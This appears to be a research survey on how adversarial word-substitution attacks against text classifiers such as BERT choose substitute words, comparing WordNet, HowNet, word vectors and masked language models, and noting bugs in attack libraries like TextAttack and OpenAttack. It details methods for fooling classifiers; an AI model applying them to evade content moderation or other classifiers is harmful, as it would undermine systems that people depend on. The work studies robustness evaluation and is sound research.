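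How much this matters depends on the classifier's task. Replacing "pie" with "ham" in a sentence about someone breaking a pie dish leaves the sentiment unchanged. In SNLI, the same swap could change the correct answer, because "a boy is eating a pie" implies that he is eating pie, but not that he is eating ham.

Zang and colleagues had human raters check only SST-2, where such swaps do the least harm. For attacks on BERT, the raters found the true label unchanged in 72.0% of the PSO attack's successes and 66.5% of a WordNet attack's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raters judged sentiment and naturalness, so they could accept a change from "pie" to "ham".

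### Candidates per word

Zang and colleagues also counted how many substitutes each source gave per word, on average:

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors with the genetic attack's filters | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

HowNet gave 3.6 to 4.1 times as many candidates as WordNet, and Zang and colleagues credit this for the higher success rates of the attacks that used HowNet. It gives more candidates partly because it labels all kinds of words, including many for which WordNet has no synonyms, and partly because its broad labels put many words into the same group.

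The figures for the vectors mostly reflect the genetic attack's strict limits. An attacker can lengthen a list of neighbours by changing a setting, but the only way to get more words from WordNet is to follow looser relations, for example from "pie" to other kinds of pastry, and those words are no longer synonyms.

### What the libraries do differently

Attackers usually reuse existing code for the lookup, and implementations differ. TextFlint, in the table below, is another library for testing language software.

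| Code | Part of speech | Phrases | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack, WordNet | Ignored | Dropped | None |
| OpenAttack, WordNet | Must match | Cut to the first word | None |
| TextFlint, WordNet | Must match | Dropped | 5 |
| TextAttack, HowNet | Must match | Dropped | None |
| OpenAttack, Chinese HowNet | Must match for at least one sense | Dropped if they contain a space | None |

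TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet* collects the single words from all of a word's synsets. For the noun "dog", this includes the verb "chase". OpenAttack avoids "chase" because it looks up only synsets with the right part of speech, but it also cuts each phrase to one word, which adds "domestic" and "canis". The code has a check that should reject phrases, but it runs after the phrases have been cut, so it never rejects anything. The same fault seems to have produced "this motion" in the examples from Ren and colleagues.

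OpenAttack also does not replace "be", "is", "are" and "am", though it does replace "was" and "were". Its documentation gives a default limit of 50 candidates, but the code sets none. TextFlint has a limit of five, and a comment in its code mentions a function for word-sense disambiguation, which means working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. However, the lookup passes on only the word and its part of speech, without the rest of the sentence, which would reveal the sense.

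WordNet lookups also lose word endings. NLTK finds the synsets of "dogs" by reducing it to "dog", and then returns dictionary forms. Neither TextAttack's nor OpenAttack's lookup restores the plural, so "the dogs were barking" can become "the cad were barking". TextAttack's lookup also offers "dog" as a synonym of "dogs", because it excludes only candidates spelled exactly the same. Some WordNet attacks may therefore succeed more because of the broken grammar than because of the new word.

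For HowNet, TextAttack downloads a precomputed bank of candidates and looks words up by spelling and part of speech. This is fast, but the candidates don't change when HowNet does. A word missing from the bank gets no substitutes, even if a newer version of HowNet covers it. The lookup restores capital letters but not word endings, so "pies" needs its own entry. A user who sets a limit gets the first candidates in the stored list, whether or not they are the closest.

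### HowNet for Chinese

HowNet is at least as useful for attacks on Chinese text as on English text, since it lists more Chinese words. Written Chinese has no spaces, so an attacker first has to split the text into words, but doesn't have to restore word endings after a substitution. OpenAttack provides lookups in both HowNet and a Chinese version of WordNet.

OpenAttack has no precomputed bank for Chinese. Its code compares the original word with every Chinese word in HowNet and accepts those that share the sememes of at least one sense. It ranks them with the score

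$$1 - \frac{\text{number of matching pairs of senses}}{\text{number of senses of the original word}}$$

and puts the lowest first. If the original has four senses and a candidate matches two of them, the score is 0.5. The ranking favours candidates that match more senses, which makes them more likely to fit whichever sense the sentence uses. It only affects the attack if the user also sets a limit, because otherwise the code returns every match.

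The search applies part of speech more loosely than Zang and colleagues' rule. A candidate must have the right part of speech in some sense, but not necessarily in the sense whose sememes match, so a word can be accepted as a noun because its verb sense matches. The search also ignores the relations between sememes. "Employer" and "employee" could both have the sememes "human" and "employ" and differ only in the relations that show who employs whom, in which case the code would treat them as synonyms.

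Two Chinese studies match sememes in the same way to identify a word's sense. Hou, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Try to Substitute*, describe HowNet as the most widely used lexical database for this task in Chinese. For each possible sense of a word, their method collects other words with the same sememes and tries them in the sentence. A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words around them, scores how well each one fits. The method chooses the sense whose substitutes have the highest average score. In "Apple is rich in nutrients", the names of other fruits should fit better than the names of other computers.

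*Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2022) built a vector for each word sense by averaging the vectors of ten words with the same sememes. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 67.9% with ordinary word vectors to 71.9% with these. This suggests that words with matching sememes are close in meaning on average. But an average can still be accurate with a few bad matches in it, whereas an attacker looks for the one candidate that fools the classifier, which may well be a bad match.

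An attacker could use the sense-finding method to discard candidates that belong to the wrong sense. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with several language models on 2,969 examples of 36 Chinese words with more than one sense. The best model chose the right sense 53.9% of the time, compared with 29.1% for random guessing. The method would therefore keep the wrong candidates almost half the time on words like these.

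## How do language models propose substitutes?

Word vectors, WordNet and HowNet offer the same substitutes for a word in every sentence, whereas a language model also takes the surrounding words into account. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A source that ignores the sentence might replace "poor" with "broke", but a language model could propose "terrible".

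The best-known attacks of this kind use BERT or another masked language model, which predicts hidden words. For any position in a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary (30,522 entries in the usual English version of BERT). The attacker takes the most probable words as candidates. This step doesn't require any queries to the victim model, because the attacker runs a separate copy of the masked language model.

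### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

An attacker can query the model in two ways. In a hidden-word query, the attacker replaces the target word with a marker called a mask and has the model fill the gap. In a visible-word query, the attacker leaves the sentence unchanged and reads the probabilities the model assigns to different words at the target word's position. The original word usually ranks first, so the attacker takes the words ranked below it. BERT can handle visible-word queries because its developers left unchanged a tenth of the words it had to predict during training.

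For a candidate $z$ at position $i$ of a text $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the two queries give these probabilities:

$$p_{\text{hidden}}(z) = p(z \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, \text{mask}, x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n)$$

$$p_{\text{visible}}(z) = p(z \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

The hidden-word formula leaves out the original word, $x_i$. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" therefore become the same input, and the model proposes the same words for "good" as for "bad". In a visible-word query the model also sees the original word, so its proposals should be closer in meaning. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives this reason for leaving the word visible, with the example that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

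The evidence that leaving the original word visible helps is mixed. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested queries with the word visible and hidden on AG News. They found more synonyms when it was visible, but fewer than one per list of 30 either way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, compared BERT-Attack, which leaves the word visible, with a version of their own attack, CLARE, that hides the word and only makes replacements. The average similarity between the original and changed texts was 0.71 for BERT-Attack and 0.72 for CLARE, so visibility brought no measurable benefit. But both attacks used the same similarity filter, which would reduce some of the difference, and they chose the words to replace in different ways.

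According to the papers that introduced them, BAE hides the word being replaced and BERT-Attack leaves it visible. Chiang and Lee mistakenly describe the reverse, possibly because BERT-Attack does use masks to rank words by importance. The mistake does not affect their counts, because they ran both types of query themselves and labelled the results by type.

### When an antonym fits perfectly

The main weakness of a masked language model as a source of synonyms is that it may propose a word that fits the grammar and context but reverses the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may propose "bad" in place of "good".

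| Word | Probability with "good" hidden | Probability with "good" visible |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| bad | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| excellent | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| cold | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| fine | 0.04 | 0.008 |

An attacker who takes the three most probable words other than "good" gets "bad", "excellent" and "cold" from the hidden-word query, and "excellent", "bad" and "fine" from the visible-word query. Leaving the word visible replaces "cold" with "fine" but keeps "bad". Getting "bad" from both queries is realistic, since BERT has trouble with antonyms for the same reason GloVe does.

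The usual filters may not remove "bad" either. It is an adjective like "good", so it passes a part-of-speech check. Chiang and Lee found that swapping in antonyms lowers a sentence encoder's similarity score about as little as swapping in synonyms, so "bad" may pass that check too. For sentiment tasks, both BERT-Attack and BAE therefore remove antonyms separately, using Mrkšić and colleagues' work on counter-fitting. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack has no antonym filter, so anyone who runs it on film reviews may be replacing "good" with "bad" and counting the result as a success.

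An antonym filter would still accept "cold", which turns praise for the food into a complaint. CLARE made a similar change in a positive Yelp review. The customer wrote that the server was new, "but that did not impact our service at all", and CLARE replaced "impact" with "enhance", which makes the sentence sound like a criticism. After this swap and one inserted word, the classifier labeled the review negative. A list of antonyms would not have caught this swap, because "enhance" is not an antonym of "impact".

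### The candidate steps of BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE

The three attacks differ in how they query the model and in how many of its proposals they keep. The table describes the versions in the original papers, except for BERT-Attack's limit of 48 candidates, a figure TextAttack's programmers got from one of the attack's developers.

| | BERT-Attack | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
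| Language model | BERT | BERT | A small version of RoBERTa |
| Proposals taken | 48 most probable | 50 most probable | All with probability above 0.005 |
| Filters on the proposals | Stop words; antonyms in sentiment tasks | Stop words, part of speech, sentence similarity; antonyms in sentiment tasks | Sentence similarity |

BERT-Attack runs the language model only once, on the original text, and gets a list of candidates for every position. This is fast, but the lists can go out of date. If the attack replaces one word, it still uses the candidates that BERT proposed for the next word before the replacement.

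To attack a word, BAE hides it in the current text, which includes any swaps already made, so it needs another run of BERT for each word. Its candidates fit the words now around them. But if an earlier swap changed the meaning, BERT bases its later proposals on the changed meaning.

Garg and Ramakrishnan compare BAE with TextFooler on the sentence "Our server was great and we had perfect service" from a Yelp review. BAE changed "great" to "decent" and "perfect" to "outstanding", while TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". BAE's version reads much better, but "decent" is weaker praise for the server than "great".

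CLARE has no fixed number of candidates. Its set for a word is

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z \in \mathcal{V} : p_{\text{hidden}}(z) > 0.005 \text{ and } \text{sim}(x, x_z) > 0.7\}$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary of 50,265 entries, $x_z$ is the text with $z$ in place of the original word, and sim is the cosine similarity that a sentence encoder gives. On average, 42 entries meet both conditions. Because the probabilities add up to one, no more than 199 entries can ever pass the first condition.

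The length of CLARE's list depends on the sentence. In "He spread butter on a slice of ___", a few words such as "bread" and "toast" probably share most of the probability, so CLARE keeps few candidates. BAE would still take 50 words, most of them poor fits, and use filters to remove the bad ones. In "She bought a ___", hundreds of words fit and none is very likely, so CLARE can keep more candidates than BAE.

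This rule would work less well when the model can see the original word. In the invented example, "good" has a probability of 0.93 when it is visible, which leaves 0.07 for the rest of the vocabulary. At most 13 other words could then have a probability above 0.005, even if many more were suitable.

TextAttack's version of CLARE uses a threshold of 0.0005 for replacements, a tenth of the published value, and keeps at most 50 candidates. With such a low threshold, the limit of 50 will often determine how many candidates it keeps, so this version behaves more like BAE.

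Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested CLARE without the language model's probabilities. They drew 200 words at random from the vocabulary and kept those that passed the similarity filter. On AG News, the success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the attack added an average of 0.71 grammatical errors per text, up from 0.17. The language model therefore makes the substitutes more fluent but excludes many words that would fool the classifier.

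### Words that the model splits into pieces

BERT's vocabulary lacks many rarer words, so BERT splits them into pieces. "Embeddings", for example, becomes "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". In a hidden-word query, the attacker can replace the whole word with a single mask and get whole words back, but in a visible-word query BERT proposes substitutes for each piece separately, and the attacker has to combine them.

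BERT-Attack does this in three steps:

1. Take the 48 most probable proposals for each piece.
2. Form every combination and join the pieces into words.
3. Use BERT to calculate each combination's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model finds a text, and keep the 48 combinations with the lowest.

If a model proposes $K$ substitutes for each of a word's $t$ pieces, there are $K^t$ combinations. With $K = 48$, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations, a three-piece word has 110,592, and "embeddings", which has four pieces, has more than five million. Many of these combinations are not English words.

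Li, Ma and colleagues found that the victim's accuracy on Yelp after the attack was 5.1% when they included words that BERT splits and 7.1% when they skipped them. They report that including these words increased the time per IMDB review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds. BERT could hardly have scored 110,592 combinations in the extra 1.8 seconds, so their code probably tries fewer combinations than the paper describes.

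TextAttack's code included a warning to users that its implementation of BERT-Attack was "super slow", and the library's developers later reduced the default number of candidates from 48 to 8, which cuts the combinations for a three-piece word to 512. Results from TextAttack's default BERT-Attack therefore depend on the library version.

Language models can also replace words that other sources lack. TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" in an AG News story about "the government's cybersecurity chief" because the word was not in its vocabulary. CLARE's candidates included "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption". These all fit the sentence, and a reader would probably still assign the story to the same topic. Only "security" is close to the original meaning.

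### Choosing the language model

CLARE succeeded about as often with a small language model as with a larger one. Its success rate was 79.1% with the small version of RoBERTa, which has 82 million parameters, and 79.3% with the standard version, which has 125 million. The small version was twice as fast.

Using BERT to attack a BERT classifier may be a disadvantage. CLARE's success rate with BERT was slightly lower, at 78.4%, and the average similarity of the changed texts fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacking a model with its own information is less efficient. Garg and Ramakrishnan propose a similar explanation for why TextFooler sometimes beat BAE against BERT. The classifier started from the same parameters as the language model, so the words BERT predicts for a sentence may do little to change the classifier's internal representation of it. Neither group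 tested this explanation directly.

Text length matters too, because the language model relies on the surrounding words. Li, Ma and colleagues expected poor substitutes in very short texts, so for pairs of sentences they also attacked the premise, which is usually longer than the hypothesis. They suggest adding candidates from synonym-based methods when there is little context.

### Combining sources

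For each word, *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combines 50 candidates from word vectors with 50 that BERT predicts when the word is hidden. The two sets can overlap, so the pool contains at most 100 words. The attack then removes candidates with a different part of speech and those that lower the sentence similarity to 0.5 or less.

In one example from MR, several attacks changed the same sentence. The original, which was already ungrammatical, ends "makes us generates an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters".

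| Attack | Source | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | "generates" to "render", "feeling" to "smell", "characters" to "eccentric" |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | "generates" to "leeds", "feeling" to "foreboding", "characters" to "specs" |
| BAE | BERT | "enormous" to "excessive", "feeling" to "need" |
| BeamAttack | Vectors and BERT | "empathy" to "pity" |

WordNet lists "smell" as a synonym of "feeling", meaning the atmosphere of a place, and "eccentric" as a synonym of "character", meaning an odd person. BAE's "excessive need of empathy" fits the sentence better but changes its meaning. BeamAttack changed only one word, replacing "empathy" with "pity", which is fairly close in meaning but less flattering to the film.

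Zhu and colleagues found that combining the two sources gave a higher success rate, and texts more similar to the originals, than using either alone. The success rate was likely to improve somewhat whatever the quality of the words, because the pooled set contains both lists. The attack explores this larger set with a beam search of width ten.

An attacker can instead use one source to propose words and another to reject them. Li, Zhang and colleagues added a filter to TextFooler that used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to remove candidates that did not fit the context. On Yelp, the success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0%. The changed texts became much more predictable to GPT-2, but the average number of added grammatical errors fell only from 1.23 to 1.21 per text. The filter could only remove words from the list that TextFooler's word vectors produced, and for many words that list may have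 had no good candidates. CLARE, which can draw on its language model's whole vocabulary, succeeded 79.1% of the time on the same dataset and added only 0.25 errors per text.

### Asking a large language model for synonyms

An attacker can also ask a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for ten synonyms of a word that fit a given sentence and keep its meaning. Unlike a hidden-word query, the request includes the original word. It can also include instructions that a masked language model cannot follow, such as to keep a verb's tense or a review's sentiment. The large language model writes out its answer instead of choosing single entries from a vocabulary, so it can propose rare words and phrases as easily as common words.

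The rest of the attack can stay the same, but the candidate set is harder to control. The model usually returns a plain list without probabilities, so the attacker cannot apply a threshold like CLARE's and has to specify the number of words in the request. The same request can also produce different words each time, so others can repeat the attack exactly only if the attacker publishes the lists.

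When an attacker asks a language model for synonyms, it may also return words that are not synonyms, especially if the attacker asks for many. If the request is for 50 synonyms of "dog", the model has to return a shorter list or fill it with words such as "puppy", "hound" and "pet", which fit many of the same sentences but do not mean the same thing.

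## Why are so many candidates related words and not synonyms?

English has few exact synonyms, and most attacks look for more candidates than a word has synonyms. Also, none of the sources records which words mean the same thing in a given sentence.

Two words are similar if they mean nearly the same thing, and related if their meanings are connected in any way. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues, 2022) compares methods of lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a given sentence. In its example, "My daughter purchased a new car", the words "automobile", "motor vehicle" and "bike" can all replace "car". The paper's table also lists "garage", which is related to "car" but not similar to it.

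| Replacement | Relation to "car" | If the old sentence is true, must the new one be? |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | Synonym | Yes |
| motor vehicle | Broader category | Yes, but it is less specific |
| bike | Another member of the same category | No |
| garage | Something associated with cars | No |

A related word can therefore read perfectly naturally and still make the sentence false.

### What goes wrong in each source

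Word vectors are based on shared contexts, so they place related words close together as well as similar ones. Roth and colleagues' example is "English", "American" and "Australian". Counter-fitting separates only listed antonyms, so many related words stay close together. Roth and colleagues greatly overstate its effect when they write that only synonyms are close to each other in counter-fitted vectors.

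Chiang and Lee list the 30 words closest to "team" in the counter-fitted embeddings, a word that TextFooler replaced in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The list includes "squad", "group" and "panel", but also "appliance", "computer", "chore", "equipment" and "remit", which TextFooler chose as the replacement.

Translation may explain why "computer" is close to "team", which is hard to explain by shared contexts. The Spanish word "equipo" can mean a team, equipment or a computer, and PPDB, which supplied the synonyms for counter-fitting, lists English phrases as paraphrases if they share a foreign translation. The neighbours even include some foreign words. "Grupo" is a neighbour of "team", and "jeu", a French word for both a set and a game, is a neighbour of "sets", as are "toys" and "gambling".

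A word also has a single vector for all its senses, and that vector mostly reflects the common ones. Arefyev and colleagues looked for substitutes for "can" in a sentence about a "big, new garbage can". A method that used only word vectors proposed "could", "should" and "would", because "can" is usually a verb.

Chiang and Lee use a film review that reads "I highly recommend it" to show the effect of pooling synonyms from all of a word's WordNet senses. In one sense, "recommend" means to express a good opinion and has the synonym "commend". In another, it means to push for something and has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". The review uses the first sense, so "commend" is a matched-sense synonym, while "urge" and "advocate" are mismatched-sense synonyms. PWWS treats all three as equally good, so it could produce "I highly urge it".

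The mismatches are often worse than that. In one news item, PWWS changed "a scientist who analyzed his blood" to "a scientist who analyzed his lineage". In another, it changed "A company founded by a chemistry researcher" to "amp company founded by a chemistry researcher", evidently because "A" is also the symbol for the ampere.

HowNet can also match the wrong sense of a word, and its broad labels add words that share only a category with the original, such as "ham" for "pie".

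Language models propose words that fit the sentence, and these may be unrelated to the original word if the model cannot see it. Arefyev and colleagues give the example "We were not able to travel in the weather, and there was no phone". Five people proposed "telephone" for "phone", but context2vec, a 2016 model that predicts a word from the words on either side, proposed "let-up", "rain" and "excuse", which make sense after "there was no" but have nothing to do with phones.

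Giving the model information about the original word helps a lot. On a standard test set, context2vec's first choice matched a word proposed by people only 7.8% of the time. This rose to 28.0% when Arefyev and colleagues combined its predictions with a measure of how close each candidate's vector was to the original word's. But the combination also brought back the weakness of vectors. For "can" in "garbage can", context2vec alone had proposed "bins" and "bucket", which fit the sentence, while the combined method proposed "could" and "cannot" because the vector reflected the verb "can".

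Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, describe a similar trade-off in RoBERTa and other masked models. When they hid the word to be replaced, the models proposed words that fitted the context but could be distant in meaning, whereas leaving it visible produced mostly synonyms and other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. To address this, they gave the model the original sentence followed by a copy with the word hidden. The model still proposed many antonyms and ungrammatical forms, so they used WordNet to filter its output.

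A model that chooses words by how well they fit the context can also miss real synonyms. *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) gives the example of "with an increase in", where "an" leads language models to favour words that begin with a vowel sound and so miss "hike" and "boost" as substitutes for "increase". An attacker who may change only one word could not use these anyway, since "an boost" is ungrammatical.

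For some purposes a related word is good enough. Vladika and colleagues argue that a substitute should fit its context and need not be a pure synonym. They asked 21 colleagues to choose substitutes in 60 questions, and the colleagues chose their method's words 43.8% of the time and words proposed by human annotators 33.0% of the time. (Two methods sometimes proposed the same word, so these figures can overlap.)

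They also replaced words in 10,000 AG News items and trained an LSTM to recognise the topics of the changed texts. It was 88.4% accurate on the original texts, 87.4% with a quarter of the words replaced and 83.0% with all of them replaced. Related words therefore preserve most of the information about a text's topic. An attack on a topic classifier could make a text report quite different events without changing its correct label. The result would still not be a valid adversarial example, because the text's meaning would have changed.

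### Near-synonyms

Even words that share a WordNet sense are rarely interchangeable. They can differ in tone, as "children" and "kids" do, or in strength, as "dislike" and "loathe" do. They can also differ in collocation, the words they usually go with. English speakers say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea".

"Commend" has this problem too. It is the only matched-sense synonym in the "recommend" example, and Chiang and Lee call it the only valid substitute. But "I highly commend it" is odd in a film review, and it praises the film without clearly advising anyone to see it.

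Linguists call such words near-synonyms. *Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) describes them as words that can replace each other in some contexts but not in all. In 2002, Edmonds and Hirst worked on a test in which a program is given a sentence with one word missing and must choose the original from a set of its near-synonyms. If the words were interchangeable, no program could do better than guessing.

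SWORDS is a benchmark for lexical substitution that measures how many listed synonyms people would really use. Lee and colleagues took 1,132 words, each in a short passage, and collected candidate substitutes from Roget's Thesaurus and from CoInCo, an earlier benchmark in which people had thought of substitutes themselves. Three raters judged whether they would consider using each candidate if they were writing the sentence. Seven more raters judged the candidates that at least one of the first three had accepted.

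| Raters who would use the candidate | Average number of candidates per word |
|---|---|
| None | 39.3 |
| Some, but no more than half | 17.3 |
| More than half | 4.1 |
| All candidates | 60.7 |

So only about one candidate in 15 was acceptable to most raters, although nearly all the candidates came from a thesaurus.

One of the sentences was "My favorite thing about her is her straightforward honesty". Eight in ten raters would have used "sincere", and seven in ten "frank" or "candid". None would have used "easy" or "elementary", which fit another sense of "straightforward", as in "a straightforward task". "Blunt" has the right sense but is less flattering, and half the raters accepted it. An attacker who identified the correct sense would rule out "easy" but still have to decide whether to allow "blunt".

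People are not very good at producing synonyms either. Most raters rejected 75.7% of the substitutes that people had proposed for CoInCo. In "Listen, man, he's not there!", for example, four people had suggested replacing "man" with "kid", but no rater would have used it.

Lee and colleagues also tested BERT on these sentences. They scored its ten best proposals with the F-score, which combines the share of proposals that are acceptable with the share of acceptable words that the model finds. If a word has $n$ acceptable substitutes, with $n$ no more than ten, and the model's ten proposals include $a$ of them, the score is

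$$F = \frac{2a}{10 + n}$$

BERT scored 10.7% with the original word hidden and 15.7% with it visible. If every word had four acceptable substitutes, the average in the test set, these scores would mean that about 0.7 and 1.1 of the ten words were acceptable. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, scored 22.7%, but it often repeated itself. It produced 64 substitutes for "zone", of which only 13 were distinct.

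### How many candidates are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee counted how many of the replacement words in real attacks are synonyms. They used a public collection of adversarial texts that KiYoon Yoo and colleagues released in 2022, and focused on attacks against a BERT classifier trained on AG News.

PWWS succeeded on 57.25% of the texts it attacked, producing 4,140 adversarial texts with 26,600 changed words. For each changed word, Chiang and Lee used NLTK to identify the word's sense in the original sentence. They then checked whether the replacement was a synonym of that sense, a synonym of another sense, or only another form of the same word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend".

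By this count, 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense in which the original word was used, 75.4% matched another of its senses and about 3.8% changed only the word's form. An appendix puts the figures for the same 26,600 replacements at 16.2%, 73.2% and 3.9%, with the other 6.7% in none of these groups. The paper does not explain the difference, but in both versions at most about a fifth of the "synonyms" match the original word's sense.

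PWWS picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence, and that may well be a synonym for the wrong sense of the original word. Synonyms for the right sense could therefore make up a larger share of the full WordNet lists than of the words PWWS picked.

For the other sources, Chiang and Lee examined whole lists of candidates. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News, they collected 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors, 30 from BERT with the word hidden and 30 from BERT with the word visible. The table shows how many words of each type a list contained on average.

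| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Mismatched-sense synonym | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

On these figures, an attacker would have to check about 136 neighbours from the vectors, or 375 proposals from BERT with the word hidden, to find one matched-sense synonym. Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the vectors' neighbours, but this is a weak test of counter-fitting because they identified antonyms using WordNet, and Mrkšić and colleagues had already used WordNet's antonyms to adjust the vectors.

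TextFooler's finished attacks contain almost the same mixture as the lists of neighbours:

| Type of word | Share of the 30 neighbours | Share of TextFooler's final replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Mismatched-sense synonym | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Another form of the same word | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Other | 90.7% | 90.9% |

TextFooler starts with 50 neighbours rather than 30, so the comparison is not exact, but its filters still seem to have done little to favour synonyms. The results were similar for three other victim models on AG News and for BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, with matched-sense synonyms making up 0.8% to 1.4% of TextFooler's replacements in each case.

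### How far to trust the counts

The split between matched and mismatched senses depends on how well NLTK identifies senses. Chiang and Lee do not name the method they used or report its accuracy. They probably used the Lesk algorithm, which dates from 1986, because NLTK's module for this task provides it. The algorithm picks the sense whose definition shares the most words with the sentence.

NLTK's *Sample usage for wsd* shows how easily word-sense disambiguation (WSD) can go wrong. Given "I went to the bank to deposit money", the algorithm chooses the sense of "bank" that means a money box. The definition of that sense shares two words with the sentence, "the" and "money". The definition of a financial institution shares the same two, since the algorithm does not match "deposits" with "deposit". The definition of a banked slope in a road also shares two, "the" and "to". Another version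 of the NLTK code returns the financial institution for the same example, presumably because it breaks the three-way tie differently.

A simple model shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose a word has $S$ senses, each with its own synonyms, and the algorithm identifies the right sense with probability $a$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If the true share of matched-sense synonyms is $m$, the measured share will be

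$$q = am + \frac{(1-a)(1-m)}{S-1}$$

"Bank" has ten senses as a noun. For words with ten senses, a measured share of 20% of swaps with the right sense would mean a true share of 33% if the algorithm were right half the time, and 55% if it were right 30% of the time. For words with five senses, the true share would be 20% in both cases. It is therefore plausible that most PWWS swaps have the wrong sense, but the figure of 75.4% is imprecise.

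The counts give another reason to doubt the sense labels. The share of synonyms that matched the sense was 18% for the vectors, 18% for BERT with the word hidden, 19% for BERT with it visible and 21% for the PWWS replacements. BERT's synonyms should match more often than the vectors' because BERT takes the sentence into account and the vectors do not. But if the algorithm often chose senses more or less at random, the shares would be about the same for every source, as they were.

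These errors do not affect the much larger finding that over 90% of the candidates from vectors and BERT are not synonyms in any sense. That finding does depend on WordNet, which is a strict standard. WordNet lists only "squad" as a synonym for this sense of "team", so "group" and "crew" count as "other", although either would fit in the headline about spaceflight. This especially disadvantages the vectors, because any of their PPDB synonyms that WordNet lacks also count as "other".

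Word endings may also have lowered the synonym count for the vectors. Chiang and Lee reduced BERT's proposals to their dictionary forms before looking for synonyms, so that "defines" could match "define". They do not mention doing this for the vectors, whose neighbours for "sets" include "defines", "establishes" and "determines".

Substitutes that people suggest often fail the WordNet test too. Arefyev and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the substitutes in CoInCo had no direct WordNet relation to the original word. WordNet did not list 18% of the substitutes for adjectives and 25% of those for adverbs with the right part of speech. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that WordNet may contain errors, but they consider being a WordNet synonym a minimum requirement for a valid replacement. The SWORDS ratings suggest that this requirement is too strict, since most raters accepted "sincere"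 for "straightforward" in a sentence where it fit, though the two are hardly synonyms elsewhere.

Chiang and Lee print examples of the "other" words and describe most of them as unrelated to the original, but they did not ask people to rate them. Their description fits BERT's proposals for "team" with the word hidden, which include "helicopter", "planet" and "blog". With the word visible, BERT's proposals are more mixed and include "crew", "club" and "company" as well as "weekend" and "button".

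The SWORDS results give a rough idea of how many good words the "other" group might contain. With the original word hidden, BERT's first ten proposals included about 0.7 that most raters would use, whereas Chiang and Lee found only 0.08 matched-sense synonyms among 30. A gap this large suggests that WordNet misses many usable substitutes, although the two studies used different texts, and news headlines are full of names that have no synonyms.

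Most candidates would still be unsuitable by the more generous standard. Raters accepted an average of 4.1 substitutes per word, even when they had about 60 to choose from. If a list of 30 candidates contained every accepted substitute, about 26 would still be words that most people would not use. SWORDS does miss some good words, however, such as "precinct" for "zone".

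## Which source gives the highest attack success rate?

No source gives the highest success rate in every experiment. HowNet does when the attacker accepts only very close neighbours from the word vectors. When the only limit is the same maximum number of candidates for every source, word vectors and masked language models do better than HowNet and WordNet. Most of this difference seems to come from how many candidates remain for each word after filtering, although the words themselves and the search algorithm also matter.

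The main evidence comes from three experiments that changed the synonym source and kept the victim model and search algorithm the same. Two of them, by Zang and colleagues and by Yoo and colleagues, found the highest success rates with HowNet. The third, *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), found the highest rates with vectors and masked language models.

### Strict limits on the vectors put HowNet first

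Zang and colleagues combined each of three sources with each of three search algorithms. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, using 1,000 correctly classified texts per dataset. These are the success rates for greedy search, in the version that PWWS uses:

| Victim and dataset | Vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 62.5% | 73.0% | 80.5% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 56.2% | 64.6% | 74.8% |
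| BERT, SNLI | 42.4% | 52.7% | 66.3% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 80.9% | 87.2% | 95.2% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 69.0% | 73.3% | 87.7% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 47.7% | 57.7% | 70.4% |

The order is the same in every row. But candidates from the vectors had to meet the genetic attack's strict limits, which leave at most four per word. The other two sources had no distance limit.

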